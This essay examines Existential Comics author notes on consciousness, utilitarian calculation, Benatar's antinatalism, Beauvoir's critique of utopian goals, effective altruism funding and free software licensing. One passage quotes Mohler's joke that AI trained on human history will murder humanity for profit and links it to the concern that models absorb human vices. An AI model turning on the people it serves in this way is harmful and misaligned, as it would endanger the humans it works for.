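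No. 644 fits less obviously with no. 626. In the note to no. 626, Mohler says that our conscious minds do something other than guess statistically at what people would say. In the note to no. 644, he says that we mostly absorb ideas "in a kind of statistical approach", as machines do. The two claims are compatible if consciousness gives people an ability that they seldom use, which is probably what he means.

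But he is using "consciousness" in two senses. People who never question anything still have the consciousness that Searle denied to computers. A man repeating propaganda understands the words he repeats, whereas Searle in the Chinese Room doesn't understand the Chinese he produces. The consciousness that Mohler recommends in no. 644 is a habit of checking one's beliefs. A functionalist would say that a machine could perform this task, and chatbots can already do some of it when they look up the source of a claim and report that it doesn't hold up. Mohler simply asserts that machines lack this ability, and nothing in the Chinese Room argument rules out a machine that carries out every step of the checking flawlessly.

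The later note also makes the Turing test look less demanding. If ordinary people mostly repeat what they have heard, then a machine that does the same imitates them accurately, and many people would also fail under close scrutiny.

### Jokes about the end of humanity

Mohler has joked about dangerous machines for years, including in the Existential Comics strip *Terminator*. The most direct of these jokes is the caption to no. 682, *The Matrix, Explained*, from late 2026. He writes that the big mistake with AI was training it on humans, because anyone who has seen human history knows that it will obviously murder us all for profit. This resembles a real concern that models trained on human writing may pick up human vices, but he doesn't develop it.

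In the note below, Mohler says the machines in *The Matrix* originally used people as computers, and the studio replaced this with the idea that people were batteries, which he calls simpler but ridiculous. He thinks the original version makes far more sense, because brains have a different architecture from AI chips and would be better at some tasks. He treats the brain here as another kind of processor, although that is the film's premise and he may not believe it.

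Mohler doesn't give a considered position on AI risk, regulation, AI art or jobs in the notes to any of these strips. After predicting murderous machines, he makes a different prediction in the caption to the next strip, *Humanity's Downfall*, where he says that on our present course humanity will die out because people don't feel like having enough children.

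## Effective altruism, utopian goals and who controls technology

Mohler has also joked about a computer that would do people's moral reasoning for them. In his author's note to *The Utilitarian Calculator* (Existential Comics no. 253), he explains utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most well-being overall. If well-being comes in units, somebody could add them up and find the best possible world, and he writes that a sophisticated enough computer could in theory determine exactly what people should do in any circumstance. In the caption, someone asks what to do with a time machine and learns that killing the first fish to step onto land would cause the greatest happiness.

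Killing the fish only helps if life on land has contained more misery than happiness, and the two philosophers in the strip disagree about this kind of calculation. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wants more pleasure and less suffering, and concludes that we should stop killing animals and give money to charity. Mohler notes that Singer used to count satisfied preferences rather than pleasure. The South African philosopher David Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity end. Mohler calls Benatar "sort of like the super-villain version of Peter Singer" and says that he shares all of Singer's basic premises.

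### Adding up a life

By a simple sum, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 3 of pain has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. Never being born has a value of 0, so the life is worth starting and makes the world better by 7.

Benatar's best-known argument, from his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, compares pain with pain and pleasure with pleasure instead of using that sum. If the person exists, the 3 units of pain are bad. If the person never exists, the absence of that pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it. So non-existence is better as far as pain goes. The 10 units of pleasure are good if the person exists, but if the person never exists, the absence of that pleasure isn't bad, because it deprives nobody. Benatar concludes that existence has no real advantage in pleasure. By this argument, never being born would be better even if the life had 10,000 units of pleasure and a single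 pinprick.

Benatar rejects turning this back into a sum by scoring the absent pain as +3 and the absent pleasure as 0, which would make existence score higher, 7 to 3. He argues that the ability to recover quickly is good for someone who often falls ill, but a person who never falls ill is no worse off without it. Similarly, he thinks pleasure is good for people who exist but no advantage over never existing. This is probably the hardest step to accept, since something good seems better than something merely not bad.

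Mohler's remark about shared premises is therefore disputable. He bases Benatar's conclusion on the claims that humans generally suffer more than they are happy and that they cause immense suffering to animals. Benatar does argue along these lines, and a utilitarian could accept both claims when weighing happiness against suffering. But Benatar's asymmetry is incompatible with that weighing. It implies that even a very happy species that harmed nobody should stop reproducing if its members felt any pain. It applies only to starting lives, so it doesn't imply that anyone already alive should die. Singer discussed Benatar's argument in a newspaper column in 2010 and concluded that, for most people, life is worth living.

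A faster computer couldn't settle this, because a programmer would first have to decide how to score absent pleasure and whether a bigger total is always better. In the note to another Singer strip, *In which Peter Singer investigates a basement flood*, Mohler explains Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets far more pleasure out of any resource than a human does. If only the total matters, we have to give the monster every resource.

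### Why people might refuse a perfect world

Mohler had already given two reasons for refusing to obey the calculator even if somebody solved these problems and it worked. They appear in his note to Existential Comics strip no. 139, "Terminator: The Simone de Beauvoir Chronicles", and come from the Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoyevsky and Simone de Beauvoir. He named the strip as a possible favourite in his 2016 interview with the Blog of the APA, where he praised Dostoyevsky, like Beauvoir, for being willing to say what people should do.

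Dostoyevsky had himself belonged to a political group that wanted democracy and freedom for Russia's serfs. The tsar's police arrested him in 1849, and he was waiting for a firing squad when a messenger brought news that his sentence had been commuted to hard labour in Siberia. The narrator of his later novel *Notes from Underground* is so protective of his freedom that he refuses out of spite to see a doctor, though he knows he is only hurting himself. As Mohler explains, the narrator thinks that no complete system of morality can work, because people will always value their own freedom above everything. If someone discovered exactly how to make everybody as happy as possible, people wouldn't do it, because it would leave no room for their own wills.

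A utilitarian can reply that a competent calculator would take this into account. If people are miserable when others run their lives, the happiest possible world leaves them plenty of choices. Dostoyevsky's narrator anticipates this reply and says that if even a man's spite could be calculated, he would go mad on purpose to escape the calculation. That may be true of the narrator, whose judgement is poor. But it is a prediction about what people would do, and as the Hume of Mohler's strips would point out, it doesn't follow that they ought to do it.

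Beauvoir didn't think rebellious spite was good enough. In Mohler's summary, taking freedom seriously includes respecting and fighting for other people's freedom. Someone who uses their freedom to suppress others is in bad faith, the existentialist term for deceiving yourself about freedom. So is anyone who gives up their will to a universal, utopian goal, because they treat the goal as an ultimate end that nobody may question. Beauvoir thought we have to judge each situation as it comes and can't, as Mohler puts it, "pass the buck" to a moral system that makes our choices for us.

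This is a better argument than Dostoyevsky's because it applies even to people who would happily obey the calculator. They have still chosen to obey it, and they are responsible for that choice every time they follow its advice. Beauvoir objects to pretending otherwise. Her objection still allows people to pursue large political goals, and Mohler doesn't seem to intend it as an attack on socialism. In the strip, Dostoyevsky raises the socialist flag, and Mohler explains that the character has apparently lost his faith in God.

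Part of the strip's dialogue comes from Beauvoir's essay *Pyrrhus and Cineas*. Cineas asks the conqueror Pyrrhus what he will do after each new victory, until Pyrrhus says that he will rest. Cineas asks why he doesn't just rest now. Beauvoir sides with Pyrrhus, though readers have traditionally thought Cineas the wiser man. She argues that all ends are temporary, so if only the final result made an activity worthwhile, nothing would be worth doing.

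Mohler later turned the worry about unquestionable goals into a joke about utilitarians. Existential Comics' *John Stuart Mill* page, which collects strips featuring the Victorian utilitarian, includes no. 325, "Utilitarian Dictator". In its caption, someone suggests banning philosophers who disagree, because "we already have it figured out". Mill gave a good answer to that in *On Liberty*, where he argued that silencing an opinion is harmful because those silencing it may be wrong. A utilitarian can keep well-being as the goal and still let everyone question it.

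### Effective altruists and longtermists

In the caption to no. 485, "A Long Term Birthday Problem" (about early 2023), Mohler attacks people who try to live by calculations like these. He calls it an "incredible coincidence" that "effective altruist/longtermism dorks" are always rich white men living comfortably off the poorest and most exploited people. He says they have discovered that the best thing for the world is to "continue as is but give like 12% of their paychecks to charity". This sounds like Mohler's own opinion, but he gives it only one sentence and doesn't defend it.

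Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its standard example of a good cause is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets in Africa. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, grew out of effective altruism, but many effective altruists don't accept it.

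Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend a stronger version, which holds that what matters most about our actions is often their long-run effects. They suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. That still gives an expected 100 trillion future people. A $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids might cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying the reduction by 100 trillion gives 50 million lives saved in expectation, or $400 each.

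They also argue that someone who values future people this way is morally required to act on it, because the benefits are so large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Beauvoir, as Mohler's note presents her, would likely object, though Mohler doesn't make the connection. In an expected-value calculation, an enormous future can outweigh almost any present concern, and people who trust the calculation may stop looking at the situation in front of them. But Greaves and colleagues argue for their premises and discuss moral views that conflict with them, so they don't treat their goal as beyond question.

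The philosopher Alice Crary gives a much fuller version of Mohler's complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in the spring of 2023. She argues that effective altruists mostly assess single interventions, such as a medical or educational programme, by how much measurable well-being they produce, and so neglect the political and economic structures that keep people poor. In her view, their money and prestige draw resources away from movements that might change those structures, so the suffering continues. She thinks rich donors like this approach because effective altruists never question how the donors got rich.

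Crary thinks longtermism makes matters worse. Longtermists rank disasters by how likely they are to end humanity, so they treat climate change, which is already killing people and driving them from their homes, as less urgent than dangerous AI or engineered diseases. She mentions that longtermism came from a group of white men at an elite university, the point Mohler leads with, but says her objections are not fundamentally about that.

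### How effective altruists reply

One reply is that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from supporting institutional change. Crary discusses a version of this reply by Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, who say that effective altruists can also evaluate social movements and use qualitative evidence from sociology and political theory. She answers that effective altruism's method rules this out. She argues that people need to know an injustice's history and how society reproduces it to understand it, and that nobody can see these things from an abstract, impartial standpoint.

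Crary's answer seems too strong. Someone can care equally about everybody's well-being and still study the history of a particular injustice to learn how to end it. There are also real cases, such as the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for laws that let people build more housing. Its first big funding was effective altruist money, as Olvera (2026) points out in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. The funder credits its grantees with leading the way to major reforms in New York and California. Greaves and colleagues list better institutional decision-making and international cooperation among longtermist aims. Even opponents now complain that effective altruists want too much change. The Trump adviser David Sacks says that organizations tied to the movement are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation, according to eNCA's *Under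 fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

So effective altruists do want some things to change, but critics can still fairly object that these reforms don't address who owns what. New housing laws, for example, mostly help private builders build. Crary makes a similar point about William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who wrote that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business and then recommended donating to effective charities. She calls his talk of systemic change empty rhetoric.

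Mohler also jokes that the giving is a token gesture. Singer answers such critics in an article posted by Jamil (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He says donors working through evaluators such as GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,100 per life. The estimate of lives saved is GiveWell's own, but even if it were several times too high, the donations would still do an enormous amount of good for people who can't wait for a change of economic system.

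Mohler's 12% is presumably a joke about the movement's best-known promise. Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* lists 11,153 people in 118 countries who have publicly committed to giving at least a tenth of their income until they retire. Its *August News* (2025) reports that pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024. The organization reached 10,000 pledgers only in August 2025, so the average was at least $5,000 each. That would be a tenth of $50,000, a comfortable but not large income.

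Accounts differ on how much of the movement's money still goes to the poorest. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA published in November 2026, that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grant-maker, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

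These figures cover one funder, and GiveWell directs a lot of other donors' money. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reports that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million that year. Adding all of this to Coefficient Giving's $150 million brings global health to about $500 million, though this may count some grants twice. So the two causes look roughly level for these two organizations in 2025. Robinson's "much more" is hard to support from these numbers, though it may well be right for earlier years and for the many smaller funders.

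Mohler is closer to the truth about who effective altruists are. Of about 2,000 people who answered a survey in 2024, 75% were white and 69% were men, and many had attended highly ranked universities. Those shares are well short of "always", and nobody knows how well the sample represents the movement. The survey had no question about income. On politics, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and fewer than 5% on the right, so most respondents presumably don't think the present system is fine.

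Effective altruists tend to agree that they are rich, and treat it as a reason to give. Giving What We Can says that anyone with $47,000 a year after tax is in the richest 2% of people in the world. A view isn't wrong because comfortable people hold it, so Mohler's "incredible coincidence" is better read as an accusation of bias, that people find reasons for whatever suits them. The accusation doesn't fit donations for bed nets very well, since the donor loses money and a stranger benefits. It fits better when donors fund their own circle. Jacobin charges that AI safety grants spread money around a self-selecting community of effective altruist researchers and activists, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Funders could reply that a new field has to pay the few people who work in it, but that wouldn't show whether the money was well spent.

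### Owning the software

Mohler makes fun of the technology industry in Existential Comics no. 86, *Silicon Valley Philosophy*, whose caption pitches a startup that is "like Uber, but for philosophy". The customer enters a location, and within 15 minutes a philosopher arrives to argue about the nature of justice. Mohler calls the service Ubermensch, after Friedrich Nietzsche's word for a higher kind of human being. The joke is about startups that sell everything as an app. Mohler admits in the comic's note that, except for Nietzsche's, the characters' lines have little to do with their philosophies.

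He was more serious when he talked to the Blog of the APA in 2016. As software controls more of our lives, he said, we should be conscious of who controls the software. He said that corporations own and control most of it and that users cannot understand or change what it does, which he called "probably not an ideal situation". Two years later, in his exchange with Elon Musk, he asked a similar question about companies that the public had helped to fund.

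Mohler draws with free software and works on Linux, a free operating system. He told the Blog of the APA that the program that runs the site is free too. He had put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who passes on a changed version to provide its source code, the human-readable instructions, on the same terms. A company can therefore sell copies, but it can't sell an improved version and keep the source code secret.

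This is a small example of the kind of change he thinks effective altruists leave out. Programmers who release work under the GPL change the terms of ownership, whereas a donor gives away some of the proceeds under the existing terms. The approach has limits, since most people can't read source code and depend on others to check and improve it. Mohler also controls only the tools he uses to make the comic. He has found his readers largely through Twitter and Facebook and his income through Patreon, and companies run all three on software he can't change.

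The GPL also covers less than it used to, because people increasingly use programs that run on somebody else's computers. Under the ordinary GPL, a company that changes a program and offers it only as a website doesn't have to publish the changes, since it never gives anyone a copy. Free software developers wrote a stricter licence, the Affero GPL, to cover such cases. In 2016 Mohler mentioned only the GPL, under which a rival could run an altered copy of his site's software and keep the changes secret.
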